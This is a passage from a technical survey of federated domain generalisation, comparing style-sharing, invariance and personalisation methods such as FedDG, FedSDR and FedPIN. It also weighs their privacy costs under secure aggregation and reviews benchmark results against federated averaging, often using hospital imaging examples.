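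Swapping backgrounds within a client also cannot remove a between-client shortcut. If every image at a hospital has the same scanner marks, the hospital has no other marks to swap in.

### Borrowing style from other clients

Style-sharing methods supply the missing variety from other hospitals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. The *amplitude spectrum* records how strong each pattern is, and the *phase spectrum* records where it lies. Amplitude mostly reflects contrast and overall appearance, while phase reflects the objects. Every client puts the amplitude spectra of its images into a bank that all clients can read. To imitate client $n$, client $k$ combines its own spectrum $A^k$ with one from the bank:

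$$A^{k\to n}=\big((1-\lambda)A^k+\lambda A^n\big)M+A^k(1-M).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for broad, low-frequency patterns and 0 elsewhere, so fine detail doesn't change. The number $\lambda$ is random, between 0 and 1. Client $k$ combines the result with the image's original phase and transforms it back into an image, which keeps its label. Liu, Chen and colleagues designed the method for outlining structures in eye photographs and prostate MRI scans.

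Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization for Image Recognition via Cross-Client Style Transfer*, define style as the mean and standard deviation of each channel of a pretrained network's features. Their method, CCST, gives an image with features $F_c$ the style $(\mu_s,\sigma_s)$ of another client by computing

$$\sigma_s\,\frac{F_c-\mu(F_c)}{\sigma(F_c)}+\mu_s$$

and decoding the result into a picture. A style consists of two vectors of 512 numbers, for either one image or a client's whole collection.

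Both methods treat style as irrelevant to the label. This is reasonable for staining differences between pathology laboratories, but disease can change style too. Fluid in the lungs whitens large areas of an X-ray, which affects the low-frequency amplitudes that FedDG exchanges. A scan of a patient with oedema could then take on the broad contrast of a healthy patient's scan while keeping the label "ill". Training on such images teaches the model to ignore some signs of the disease. A client could avoid the exchange by randomly changing the intensity of its own images, but this carries the same risk of altering signs of disease. *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) also notes that such techniques have had little testing in federations whose clients hold different types of scan.

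The method in *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues, 2025) exchanges features instead of images and needs three steps before ordinary rounds begin.

1. Each client trains alone and sends the server only its final classifier layer, together with the mean and variance of the features entering that layer.
2. For each client, the server starts from random vectors and adjusts them until the client's classifier assigns them the intended labels and their mean and variance match. This yields 200 artificial feature vectors per client.
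3. The server uses them to train a translator $G$, which converts a feature vector from client $d$'s style to client $d'$'s while keeping the class, and sends it to all clients.

During the rounds, each client adds the penalty $\|g(x)-G(g(x),d,d')\|^2$ to its loss, where $g$ is its encoder. The penalty is small when translation into another client's style barely changes the features. When averaging, the server gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect a client's output.

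The method reached 88.2% on PACS, compared with 82.3% for FedAvg. When Palakkadavath and colleagues removed both the penalty and the weighted averaging, the rest of the method still reached 86.8%, so these additions account for 1.4 of the 5.9 points gained. On OfficeHome, the two components added 0.7 points. One weakness may be that the server trains the translator only once, on classifiers that the clients trained separately, while the encoders keep changing. In the same comparison, CCST gained 4.2 points over FedAvg on PACS but none on OfficeHome.

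### What the clients reveal

The methods differ greatly in what clients share. The table lists what each client shares besides its model update, and whether the method could run if the server learned only sums over the clients.

| Method | Shared besides the model update | Who receives it | Are sums enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, FedSR | nothing | – | yes |
| FedADG | the generator's parameters | server | yes |
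| FedGen | one mask value per feature | server | yes |
| FedIIR | the gradient of the classifier | server | yes |
| FedDDL | average features of each class | server | yes |
| FedOMG | nothing, but the server compares the updates | server | no |
| Latent-space inversion | its classifier layer with feature means and variances, once | server | no |
| CCST | feature means and standard deviations, per image or per client | server and all clients | no |
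| FedDG | an amplitude spectrum for every image | all clients | no |

Liu, Chen and colleagues defend the last row by pointing out that the phase never leaves the client and that nobody can rebuild the image from the amplitude alone. *Frequency-Based Federated Domain Generalization for Polyp Segmentation* (2024) makes a similar argument and limits the exchange to the low frequencies. Zhang, Lei and colleagues object that amplitude spectra contain enough class information to train a classifier, so a hospital's spectra could reveal something about its patients' diagnoses. Nguyen, Torr and Lim also regard this exchange as a data leak. A single average over thousands of patients, as in CCST's client-wide style, reveals much less about any one of them.

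The model update can leak images as well as words. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) showed that a few images in a batch of 100 could be recognised from one client's update, although most could not.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reduces this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In the basic version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 5, and their secret numbers are 40 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 12 for B and C. A sends $2+40+7=49$, B sends $3-40+12=-25$ and C sends $5-7-12=-14$. The server adds these to get 10, the correct sum, but each message by itself looks random. Practical systems do this for every parameter and handle clients that drop out halfway.

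Secure aggregation conflicts with learning invariant features because spurious features show up as differences between clients, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Latent-space inversion and FedOMG need each client's contribution separately. FedADG, FedGen and FedIIR avoid the problem because each client compares itself with an average.

Some comparisons can also be rewritten as sums. The agreement score in gradient masking is an average of gradient signs, so the clients could submit their signs to a second secure sum. If they also submitted the squares of their gradients, the server could compute how much the gradients vary across clients for each parameter without learning which clients differ.

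Secure aggregation, however, protects a federation of a few hospitals less than a phone network with hundreds of clients per round. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum and obtain the other's. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports that, in a test with handwritten characters, an attack could still reconstruct about 30% of the images from the combined update of four clients with 50 images each.

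### Do invariant features leak less?

Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021), in *Towards Causal Federated Learning For Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*, argue that invariance and privacy support each other. A model that has memorised its training data behaves differently on records it has seen, which helps an outsider infer whether a given person's record was among them (membership inference). Francis and colleagues expect a model built on causal features to memorise less, because it performs more evenly on familiar and unfamiliar data, and they cite earlier theory linking causal models to stronger privacy guarantees.

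They trained their method, CausalFed, on three sets of altered images and measured how often a membership test was right.

| Data | FedAvg: membership test correct | CausalFed with IRM: membership test correct | FedAvg: training accuracy | CausalFed with IRM: training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 79.2% | 56.9% | 80.3% | 59.3% |
| Rotated MNIST | 84.4% | 64.4% | 85.2% | 80.2% |
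| Rotated Fashion MNIST | 76.6% | 55.7% | 81.4% | 71.5% |

If half of the tested records were training records, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reduction is large. But CausalFed also fitted its training data less closely in all three cases, and models that do so tend to leak less. Francis and colleagues did not compare CausalFed with a FedAvg model trained only to the same training accuracy, which would show whether invariance itself protects the data. They also report better resistance to attacks that infer which client a record came from. This is plausible for a model that ignores client-specific features, but they give no figures.

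The larger problem with CausalFed is that, during training, each client sends the server the features and label of every example so that the server can compute the IRM penalty. This exposes far more than any method in the earlier table, regardless of what the finished model leaks. Later, Nguyen, Torr and Lim ruled out sharing representations between clients, and Palakkadavath and colleagues warned that even the feature statistics of all a network's layers can help someone reconstruct training images. An invariance penalty also doesn't prevent leaks from updates, because each client's update still depends on its images.

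Francis and colleagues acknowledge the concern in an appendix and propose a variant, CausalFedGSD. The server sends every client a small dataset drawn from several environments, and each client computes the IRM penalty on this dataset together with its own data. Each client can then compare its data with data from other environments without sending out any features. For chest X-rays, the public collections could supply the shared dataset.

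## What if a feature is reliable at one client and not at others?

The comparisons between clients described so far reject every feature whose link with the label varies, but some of those features are reliable at one client. Suppose client A in the shape-and-colour example is a children's hospital and client B treats adults. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Both clients also measure a blood marker that the disease raises only in children, so the marker matches the label 90% of the time at A and 50% at B, where it carries no information. Colour matches the label at the same rates as the marker, but only because of A's current scanner.

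The marker and colour both have a best weight of 2.20 at A and 0 at B, so an invariant predictor uses neither. The table shows the accuracy of three models fitted to A's data. Neither feature is informative at the new hospital.

| Model | A today | A if the colours reverse | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only (invariant) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape, marker and colour | 94.5% | 70.5% | 62.5% |
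| Shape and marker | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The invariant model is the best for the new hospital but the worst for A today. Differences in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals cause the same conflict, because a model that must give the same prediction for the same shadow everywhere can't match each hospital's true risk of pneumonia.

If only hospital A performs a test, its result is blank at hospital B. IRM's condition compares hospitals only at feature values that occur at both, so the test never violates it. The model may keep the test, but for the same reason it may keep a shortcut that exists only at A. Methods that match feature distributions across clients, such as FedADG, would tend to remove both.

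### Which hospital the model serves

An invariant model suits a hospital that joins later and has no labelled data, but it can be a poor choice for a participating hospital. *Global Layers* (Obeidi, 2023) gives the extreme case of two clients that apply opposite rules to the same inputs. Averaged over both clients, every input has a 50% chance of either label, so a single model fails both, even with a better optimiser.

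Obeidi gives each client private input and output layers and shares only the layers between them, which also lets hospitals with different record fields train together. In a test on forest data from four areas of Colorado, one area's client reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 when it trained alone and 0.80 with FedAvg.

Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, gives a single model 32 extra numbers that summarise the variation in a client's features and labels. With CIFAR-10 divided among five groups of clients that held different classes, this model reached 92.9% accuracy, about the same as a separate model for each group (92.7%) and far above FedAvg (32.5%). But Brännvall trained it on pooled data to isolate the effect of the extra numbers.

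In both papers, each client's test data had the same distribution as its training data, so the results apply to a participating hospital whose data distribution stays the same. If the extra numbers identify the client, they could also let a network learn each client's shortcuts separately, as the border did in the earlier example.

Tang, Guo and Zhang (2022), in *Exploiting Personalized Invariance for Better Out-of-distribution Generalization in Federated Learning*, consider a participating client whose data may change, for instance because its training photographs come from local cameras and its later ones from the web. They want a model for that client that uses every feature that stays predictive there, a goal they call *personalised invariance*. They point out that IRM with clients as environments discards the client's own valid features along with the spurious ones.

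Their theorem gives a lower bound on the loss. If a share $p$ of the clients each have an invariant feature of their own that carries $\delta$ bits of information about the label, personalised invariant features are on average at least $p\delta$ bits more informative than the shared ones. This is true only if $\delta$ counts information that the shared features lack. In the example, the marker alone gives 0.53 bits about the label but adds only 0.41 bits once shape is known.

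### Why local fine-tuning brings shortcuts back

To personalise an invariant model, hospitals could train it jointly and then each fine-tune it on their own data. Suppose A starts from the shape-only model, with a weight of 1.10 on shape and 0 on the marker and colour. The gradient of A's loss is then 0 for shape and −0.30 for both the marker and colour. Fine-tuning therefore raises the weights on the marker and colour by the same amount and ends with the model in the second row of the table.

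Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the shared one doesn't help either, because that shrinks both weights equally. The method from 2022 keeps the model close to a shared invariant model and also applies an invariance penalty across the client's own environments. The penalty can reveal that colour is unreliable if A has data from several scanners. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare, and a model that uses colour to fit A's data perfectly also satisfies IRMv1's penalty.

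Experiments show the same effect. Tang and colleagues trained a federated version of IRM on Colored MNIST and tested it in 11 environments, where colour matched the label in 0% to 100% of images, in steps of 10%. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in the worst environment from 46.4% to 14.3% and raised average accuracy from 49.1% to 54.3%. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning barely changed worst-case accuracy, from 60.4% to 60.3%, so the loss in worst-case accuracy depends on how easily the network can relearn the shortcut.

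### How FedSDR separates shortcuts from local knowledge

Tang and colleagues' own method, FedSDR, finds the shortcuts first and then keeps each client's model away from them. It starts from a causal graph with two kinds of indicator, $U$ for the client and $E$ for the environment. The client $U$ influences the personal invariant features $Z^U$, such as the marker. The environment $E$ influences the shortcut features $Z_S$, such as colour. The graph also contains global invariant features $Z^g$, such as shape, and the label $Y$, which influences the shortcuts too. Two independence conditions follow:

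$$Z_S\perp U\mid Y,E\qquad\text{and}\qquad (Z^g,Z^U)\perp Z_S\mid Y.$$

The condition on the left means that shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the client, so two hospitals with the same scanner leave the same marks on scans of patients with the same diagnosis. The condition on the right means that, among patients with the same diagnosis, these marks give no information about the real signs of disease.

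The clients use the left-hand condition to train a shared shortcut extractor $\Psi$. For each training environment $i$ there is a classifier $\omega_i$, trained on top of $\Psi$ by the clients that hold data from that environment. The extractor minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}\Big[R_u(\omega\circ\Psi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\|\omega_i(\Psi(X))-\omega_j(\Psi(X))\|^2\Big)\Big],$$

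where $R_u$ is the loss at client $u$, $N$ is the number of clients and $\omega$ is a common classifier. The loss term makes the features predictive. The other term rewards features on which the environments' classifiers disagree, which is the opposite of FedIIR's aim. In practice, Tang and colleagues cap that reward so that it can't dominate the loss.

Each client then trains its own predictor, made of a feature extractor $\Phi_u$ and a classifier $\omega_u$, by minimising

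$$R_u(\omega_u\circ\Phi_u)+\gamma\,I(\Phi_u;\Psi\mid Y).$$

The conditional mutual information $I(\Phi_u;\Psi\mid Y)$ measures how much the client's features reveal about the shortcuts among examples with the same label.

1. The server sends $\Psi$ and the environment classifiers to the participating clients.
2. Each client updates its private predictor with the penalty.
3. It updates $\Psi$ and the classifiers of the environments it has data from.
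4. It returns these to the server, which averages them. The predictor stays at the client.

Mutual information takes a lot of computation, so the clients use a covariance instead. They multiply each example's features by the difference between its shortcut value and the average shortcut value for its label, and average the products. If $\Psi$ extracts colour, this penalty at A is zero for a representation that contains shape or the marker, and $0.36\gamma$ for one that contains colour. Covariance misses some nonlinear relations, so a network could in principle still encode colour in a way the penalty doesn't detect.

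Tang and colleagues prove that $\Psi$ captures all the shortcuts and nothing else if $\lambda$ is well chosen and the data meet several conditions. The features must be Gaussian and linearly mixed, and the federation must have more environments than shortcut dimensions. Label frequencies must be the same at every client, and the labels must be equally common in every environment. Tang and colleagues also prove that, given such a $\Psi$ and a suitable $\gamma$, each client obtains its best personalised invariant predictor.

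Since $\Psi$ is only a helper, a hospital can meet the label condition by training $\Psi$ on a balanced subset. At the NIH, where pneumonia prevalence is 1.2%, that subset would contain only 2.4% of the images. The hospital can still train the predictor on all its data, so that the predictor learns the true prevalence.

The harder requirement is that the environments differ from the clients. Suppose there are four hospitals of equal size, a children's and an adults' hospital with A's scanner and a children's and an adults' hospital with B's. The marker then matches the label in 70% of cases with either scanner, while colour matches it in 90% with one and 50% with the other, so $\Psi$ finds only colour. But if A and B are the only hospitals, the environments are the same as the clients. The classifiers then differ as much on the marker as on colour, so FedSDR removes both.

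The right-hand condition can also fail in real hospitals. If the sickest patients get their X-rays from portable machines, the machine's marks are related to the size of the shadows even among patients with pneumonia. The penalty would then push the model to ignore part of a real sign of pneumonia.

### What FedSDR achieved

The table gives Tang and colleagues' results with six to eight clients. Each client had data from one environment and only some of the digits, bird species or object classes. Each cell shows the accuracy in the worst test environment and the average across all test environments, in per cent. FedPAC is a personalised method in which clients align their feature extractors but keep their own classifiers.

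| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | Waterbirds | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 3.4 / 51.0 | 0.2 / 50.0 | 54.1 / 68.0 | 41.7 / 47.7 |
| FedIIR | 47.3 / 48.4 | 48.1 / 49.2 | 61.2 / 70.9 | 47.0 / 51.6 |
| FedPAC | 1.0 / 50.1 | 0.2 / 50.1 | 45.1 / 65.6 | 49.9 / 54.2 |
| FedSDR | 53.9 / 55.6 | 56.9 / 61.9 | 65.3 / 73.2 | 52.1 / 56.2 |

FedSDR has the best score in every column, but its lead on Colored MNIST means little because it averages only 55.6% over the 11 test environments. Guessing averages 50%, as does a model that always follows colour. FedSDR's score shows that it avoids the colour shortcut but learned little about the digits. With 80 clients, its average fell to 51.9%. The PACS scores are also far below those in the earlier comparisons, although the set-ups differ.

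The differences are much clearer on an artificial dataset built to satisfy the linear theory, with 100 clients, ten training environments and six shortcut dimensions. FedIIR, which keeps only what all clients share, averaged 70.8% accuracy, with 67.4% in the worst of 5,000 test environments. FedPAC, which keeps the shortcuts, averaged 98.8% but fell to 9.0% in the worst environment, where the shortcuts reversed. FedSDR averaged 96.1% and reached 92.5% in the worst, close to the roughly 97.5% of a model given the right features in advance. Dropping local knowledge, as FedIIR does, therefore lowered average accuracy by about 25 points compared with FedSDR.

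Two details weaken the evidence from the image datasets. Tang and colleagues tuned all the methods on a validation environment where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, but a hospital has no advance data in which the shortcut is reversed. Tuning also had a large effect, with FedSDR's worst-case accuracy on Colored MNIST falling from 53.9% at $\gamma=10{,}000$ to 1.8% at $\gamma=1{,}000$.

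With $\lambda=0$, the method doesn't compare environments. The extractor is an ordinary model that learns whatever predicts the label, and each client's model must avoid what the extractor learned. This version reached 61.9% in the worst Waterbirds environment, compared with 43.8% with no penalty ($\gamma=0$). Rewarding disagreement between environments raised the score to 65.3% at the best setting of $\lambda$, but $\lambda=1$ gave no improvement (61.7%). Much of the gain may therefore come from assuming that whatever a network learns most easily is a shortcut.

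All these tests evaluate participating clients on changed data. A hospital that joins later would have to train a predictor on its own labelled scans, with the shared $\Psi$ as a guide. Tang and colleagues describe a variant that also averages the predictors into one shared model, but they report only the personalised models' scores for it.

### Using the shared features as an anchor: FedPIN

*Causally Motivated Personalized Federated Invariant Learning with Shortcut-Averse Information-Theoretic Regularization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents FedPIN, the same research group's next method, which doesn't need the environment labels that FedSDR requires. FedPIN uses the global invariant features as an anchor. Its causal graph adds an arrow from the global features to the personal ones. In this graph, personal features are related to the global features among examples with the same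 label, while shortcuts are not.

The clients first train the anchor $\Phi_g$ together. One classifier predicts the label from the features alone and another also receives the client's index. If the index lowers the loss, the features behave differently at different clients, and a penalty proportional to the difference pushes them towards invariance. Each client then trains its own extractor $\Phi_u$ and classifier $\omega_u$ with the objective

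$$R_u(\omega_u\circ\Phi_u)-\lambda\,I(\Phi_u;\Phi_g\mid Y)+\gamma\,H(\Phi_u),$$

which rewards features related to the anchor and uses the entropy $H$ to penalise any extra information. In practice, a contrastive loss replaces the mutual information. It pulls the personal features of an image towards its anchor features and away from the features of an ordinary locally trained model. A penalty on the variance replaces the entropy.

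FedPIN roughly matched FedSDR on Colored MNIST and beat it on the other datasets, most clearly on Waterbirds. Its accuracy there was 73.8% in the worst environment and 75.8% on average, compared with 63.4% and 71.5% for the anchor model alone. Without the anchor term ($\lambda=0$), the personalised models fell to 64.0% in the worst Waterbirds environment and 20.2% on Colored MNIST, so most of the protection against unreliable features comes from that term.

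This protection covers only local knowledge that is related to the shared features. In the children's hospital, the marker and shape vary independently among patients with the same label, so FedPIN's extra terms treat the marker like colour. FedPIN can also make the opposite mistake and protect an unreliable feature, because the marks left by a portable machine are related to severity and therefore to the anchor.

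The derivation assumes that client and environment are independent. That fits Tang and colleagues' medical example, in which the clients are users with different physical characteristics and the environments are hospitals, because one person can visit several hospitals. It doesn't fit a federation in which each client is a hospital with its own scanner.

### Keeping the union: FedUni

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causality Inspired Federated Learning for OOD Generalization* that averaging leaves a feature extractor with roughly the causal features that all clients share, and that the discarded ones could help on unfamiliar data. Their method, FedUni, instead trains a large extractor to detect every causal feature found at any client. A compressor then discards the features that are inactive in a given input. Each client also trains with a generator of counterfactual examples,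 which are altered versions of its data that simulate a change of distribution.

This design could help both kinds of hospital. A children's hospital that joins later would benefit from the marker that A discovered, which an invariant model would have dropped. Zhang and colleagues report significantly better OOD generalisation than existing methods. *FedSDWC* (2025) also uses variable features alongside invariant ones, and describes the assumption that a suitable invariant representation exists as restrictive.

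A union is riskier than an intersection if the clients misjudge which features are causal, because it keeps every client's shortcuts, while an intersection removes any shortcut that exists at only one client. FedUni therefore depends heavily on its counterfactual examples, and a generator can vary the scanner's marks independently of the disease only if it can already separate the two. The compressor has a similar problem at a new hospital without labels, where it can discard the marker in adults only if the input shows that the patient is an adult.

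### What could tell a local sign from a shortcut

With one environment per client, A's and B's data give no reason to treat the marker and the colour differently. At each client, the two match the label equally often, and both are independent of shape given the label, so swapping the "marker" and "colour" columns would leave the data looking the same. Any method that keeps one and drops the other must rely on outside information or on an assumption, such as FedSDR's environment labels or FedPIN's anchor.

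Later data from A would help most directly. When the hospital replaces its scanner, the marker should still match the label 90% of the time, but colour may not. With 200 labelled cases from the new scanner, a drop from 90% to 80% would be more than three times the sampling error. The hospital's archive probably contains earlier changes of equipment, so it may not need to wait. Splitting the data by machine turns one client into several environments, but the split is informative only if the patients are similar across machines. Patients in Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department were not.

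Another children's hospital with a different scanner could provide the same evidence without a wait, if someone records which hospitals resemble each other and how. To find marks left by equipment, a hospital can also scan the same patients on two machines. The patients' disease hardly changes between the two scans, so features that do change come from the machine or from how staff used it. This test would not expose a chest drain, which stays in place for both scans. Only medical knowledge would settle that case, because the drain is inserted after the diagnosis.

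A feature that is reliable at only one hospital can become shareable if the model also receives the variable that explains why. The marker looks unreliable across hospitals because their patients differ in age. If the model also receives the patient's age, "a raised marker in a child" can mean the same thing at every hospital, and a second children's hospital can check whether it does. If so, the feature is invariant in the ordinary sense, and a hospital that joins later could use it without personalised training.

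## Do these methods beat plain federated averaging on benchmarks?

FedAvg is hard to beat on benchmarks that test a model on images from an unseen style, camera or hospital. Methods that beat it in their original papers have often lost to it in other researchers' comparisons. Some methods clearly beat it on data with a known shortcut, where the score is accuracy on the worst-off group.

### Fourteen methods on seven datasets

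The broadest comparison, by Bai and colleagues (ICLR 2024), used 100 clients and seven datasets. Earlier tests had usually given each training environment its own client, which often meant only three clients. Bai and colleagues measured each dataset's difficulty by dividing the test score of an ordinary pooled model by the score of a model that had also trained on part of the test environment.

| Dataset | Task | Environments | Ratio |
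|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | recognise handwritten characters | writers | 1.00 |
| PACS | recognise seven kinds of object | picture styles | 0.96 |
| IWildCam | identify animals in photographs | wildlife cameras | 0.45 |
| Camelyon17 | find breast cancer in tissue slides | hospitals | 0.97 |
| CelebA | recognise hair colour | gender | 0.66 |
| CivilComments | detect malicious comments | demographic groups | 0.98 |
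| Py150 | complete program code | code repositories | 0.97 |

A generalisation method has little to gain when the ratio is near 1, and only the wildlife photographs and CelebA leave much room for improvement. Unlike the other datasets, CelebA and CivilComments test groups that already appear in the training data, so the aim is to serve every group well rather than to generalise to a new client.

A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how the environments are spread over the clients. Suppose environment $d$ has $n_d$ examples, there are $C$ clients, and $k_d$ of them specialise in $d$. Client $c$ then receives

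$$n_{d,c}=\lambda\,\frac{n_d}{C}+(1-\lambda)\,s_{d,c}\,\frac{n_d}{k_d}$$

examples from $d$, where $s_{d,c}$ is 1 if the client specialises in $d$ and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda=1$ all clients hold the same mixture. At $\lambda=0$, if there are at least as many clients as environments, each client holds data from only one. In PACS, for example, the 100 clients share the cartoons and sketches and have about 50 training images each. At $\lambda=0.1$, a client that specialises in sketches holds about 48 sketches and two cartoons.

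Bai and colleagues gave each method eight search runs per dataset. They chose the settings and the stopping round by the score on environments used for neither training nor testing. For PACS, they used the art paintings for this purpose and the photographs for the test. A federation could do the same by keeping one hospital out of training and having it score the candidate models. With only two or three training environments, holding one out leaves just one or two to train on. In that case, Bai and colleagues recommend choosing the model on new data from the training environments.

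### When a client has only one environment

Six of the methods, including IRM, come from research on centralised training. The other five are GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group; Fish, which aligns the gradients of different environments; MMD and DeepCoral, which match feature distributions; and Mixup, which trains on blends of examples. Bai and colleagues ran each method on every client and averaged the resulting models as usual.

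When a client has only one environment, as at $\lambda=0$ on most of the datasets, these methods have nothing to compare. GroupDRO has one group, MMD and DeepCoral have one feature distribution, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero at the client's own best model. So each method reduces to ordinary local training, and Bai and colleagues report no separate score for it. FEMNIST and Py150 are exceptions because they have thousands of environments, so each of the 100 clients holds many of them even at $\lambda=0$ and the methods can still run. On Py150 the best of these methods, Fish, matched FedAvg at 0.64. In the strictest version of the analogy between clients and environments, each hospital is exactly one environment, so a method has to compare clients with each other, through the server or a shared reference.

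Even when clients hold a little data from other environments, comparing environments can be too noisy to help. On PACS, IRM's accuracy fell from 0.92 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.86 at $\lambda=0.1$, where its penalty for one of the two styles was computed from about two images per client. Fish's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while FedAvg's stayed at 0.95 to 0.96.

### Results by type of data

The remaining methods can all run when each client has only one environment. FedProx keeps each client's model close to the shared one, SCAFFOLD corrects the clients' steps for drift, and AFL (agnostic federated learning) gives more weight to the environments with the highest loss. The others are gradient masking, FedDG's style exchange, and two methods that constrain the features, FedADG and FedSR. The baseline that Bai and colleagues label FedAvg is actually FedAdam, a variant in which the server applies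 the averaged update with an adaptive optimiser.

The table gives the scores at $\lambda=0$. The score is accuracy for PACS, Camelyon17 and Py150, and worst-group accuracy for CelebA and CivilComments. For IWildCam it is the F1 score averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Method | PACS | IWildCam | Camelyon17 | CelebA | CivilComments | Py150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
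| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| FedAvg | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| FedProx | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| AFL | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| FedDG | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.46 | – | – |
| FedADG | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.60 | – | – |
| FedSR | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
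| Gradient masking | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

No federated method in the table beats FedAvg on PACS, IWildCam, Camelyon17 or Py150. On IWildCam's wildlife photographs, FedAvg's score drops steadily as the clients separate, from 0.30 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.20 at $\lambda=0$. Much of this loss is unrelated to unseen cameras, since FedAvg at $\lambda=0$ reached only 57% of the score of pooled training even on new photographs from the training cameras. The client count for this experiment is also unreliable, because the results table gives 100 but the timing table gives 243, the number of training cameras. The empty cells for IRM and the other centralised methods make sense only with one camera per client.

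On the hospital slides of Camelyon17, FedAvg scored 0.95 at every $\lambda$, and several methods tied with it when the clients held mixtures. FedAvg even beat pooled training, possibly because infrequent communication acts as mild regularisation. Bai and colleagues found that, with total computation fixed, accuracy on PACS peaked at only ten communication rounds. The Camelyon17 test covers a single unseen hospital after training on three, so a gap of one or two points may not hold at another hospital.

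On FEMNIST, FedProx scored 0.86 and FedAvg 0.83. The writers in this dataset differ too little to make generalising across them hard, so the gain must come from better training.

CelebA is the dataset with a clear shortcut. Few of its men are blond, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour and fail on blond men. At $\lambda=0$ each client has pictures of only one gender, so gender and hair colour are correlated between clients. FedAvg's accuracy on the worst group fell from 0.61 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.45 at $\lambda=0$, while SCAFFOLD reached 0.80 and AFL 0.83. Bai and colleagues write that only FedDG beat FedAvg on CelebA, but in their table SCAFFOLD, AFL and FedADG beat FedAvg by far more than FedDG did at $\lambda=0$. FedDG's lead over FedAvg was 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs.

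SCAFFOLD's gain probably doesn't come from finding invariant features. In theory it reaches the optimum of the average loss, which pooled training also targets, and its score of 0.80 is about the same as pooled training's 0.77. It seems to undo damage from local training. AFL improves a little more because it reweights the groups, but the best pooled methods scored higher, with 0.89 for IRM and 0.87 for GroupDRO.

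The centralised methods also did well on the two worst-group datasets when the clients held mixtures. On CelebA at $\lambda=0.1$, DeepCoral reached 0.78 and IRM 0.74, compared with 0.52 for FedAvg. On CivilComments at $\lambda=1$, MMD reached 0.63 and IRM 0.59, compared with 0.36 for FedAvg. A large hospital with several departments and scanners could benefit from running such a method on its own data if it records which department each image came from.

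AFL's success does not carry over to the wildlife photographs, where it scored 0.03. Focusing on the worst environment makes sense with two large groups, but with 243 cameras it may mean training mostly on a few with poor or unusual pictures.

### Why methods did better in their own papers

FedSR beat FedAvg by 3.4 points on PACS in the paper that introduced it, but trailed it by 42 points in the benchmark. The number of clients explains part of this discrepancy. When Bai and colleagues varied it on PACS, most generalisation methods got much worse beyond ten clients, and FedADG and FedSR failed beyond 20. FedAvg and FedDG hardly changed. The benchmark is therefore a good reason for caution in a federation of many small clients, but weaker evidence about five large hospitals.

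Tuning is another reason, because eight runs may be enough for FedAvg, which has little to tune except its learning rate, but can't cover FedADG's tens of settings. FedSR's two penalties ended up with the same weights on all seven datasets, which suggests that the search mainly adjusted the learning rate. Bai and colleagues therefore measured how well each method does with modest tuning, which is probably what a hospital network could manage. Some methods also take much more computing time. On Camelyon17, one round took 845 seconds with FedAvg, 9,945 with FedADG and 15,784 with FedDG.

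Papers that introduce a method probably have the opposite bias, since nobody writing them has a stake in the baseline doing well. FedAvg's reported average accuracy over the four held-out styles of PACS was 77.9% in the FedADG paper, 80.3% in the FedSR paper, 82.3% in the experiments of Palakkadavath and colleagues and 82.7% in the FedOMG paper. This spread of almost five points, which presumably comes from different networks and training schedules, is larger than many of the gains these papers report. FedADG beat FedAvg on PACS in both its own paper and the FedSR paper but trailed it by 1.9 points in the benchmark.

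The benchmark includes neither FL Games nor FedIIR, so masking is the only method it tests that compares clients' gradients. It also uses a single split of PACS, so its scores of about 95% are not comparable with averages over all four styles.

### Do these benchmarks contain shortcuts?

Benchmarks whose domains are picture styles mostly lack the kind of shortcut that invariance methods target. In PACS, for example, the style reveals little about the class. Najafi, Tavassolipour and Shariatpanahi (2026), in *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning under Feature Skew*, explicitly assume that an image depends on its class and on a client-specific appearance, and that class and appearance are approximately independent. This is covariate shift with no misleading correlation, so a method that removes spurious features has little to remove.

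Simple remedies can work well in this situation, since changing an image's appearance at random loses no information about its class. Back de Luca, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation*, studied digits that each client had rotated by a fixed angle between 0° and 60°. If every client also rotates its images by a random angle of up to 45° in either direction, the images of the client at 0° range from −45° to 45° and those of the client at 15° from −30° to 60°. The total variation distance between the two sets of angles then falls from 1 (no overlap) to 0.17. The generalisation bound of Guo and colleagues includes a distance of this kind, which can be reduced by changing the data but not by changing the model.

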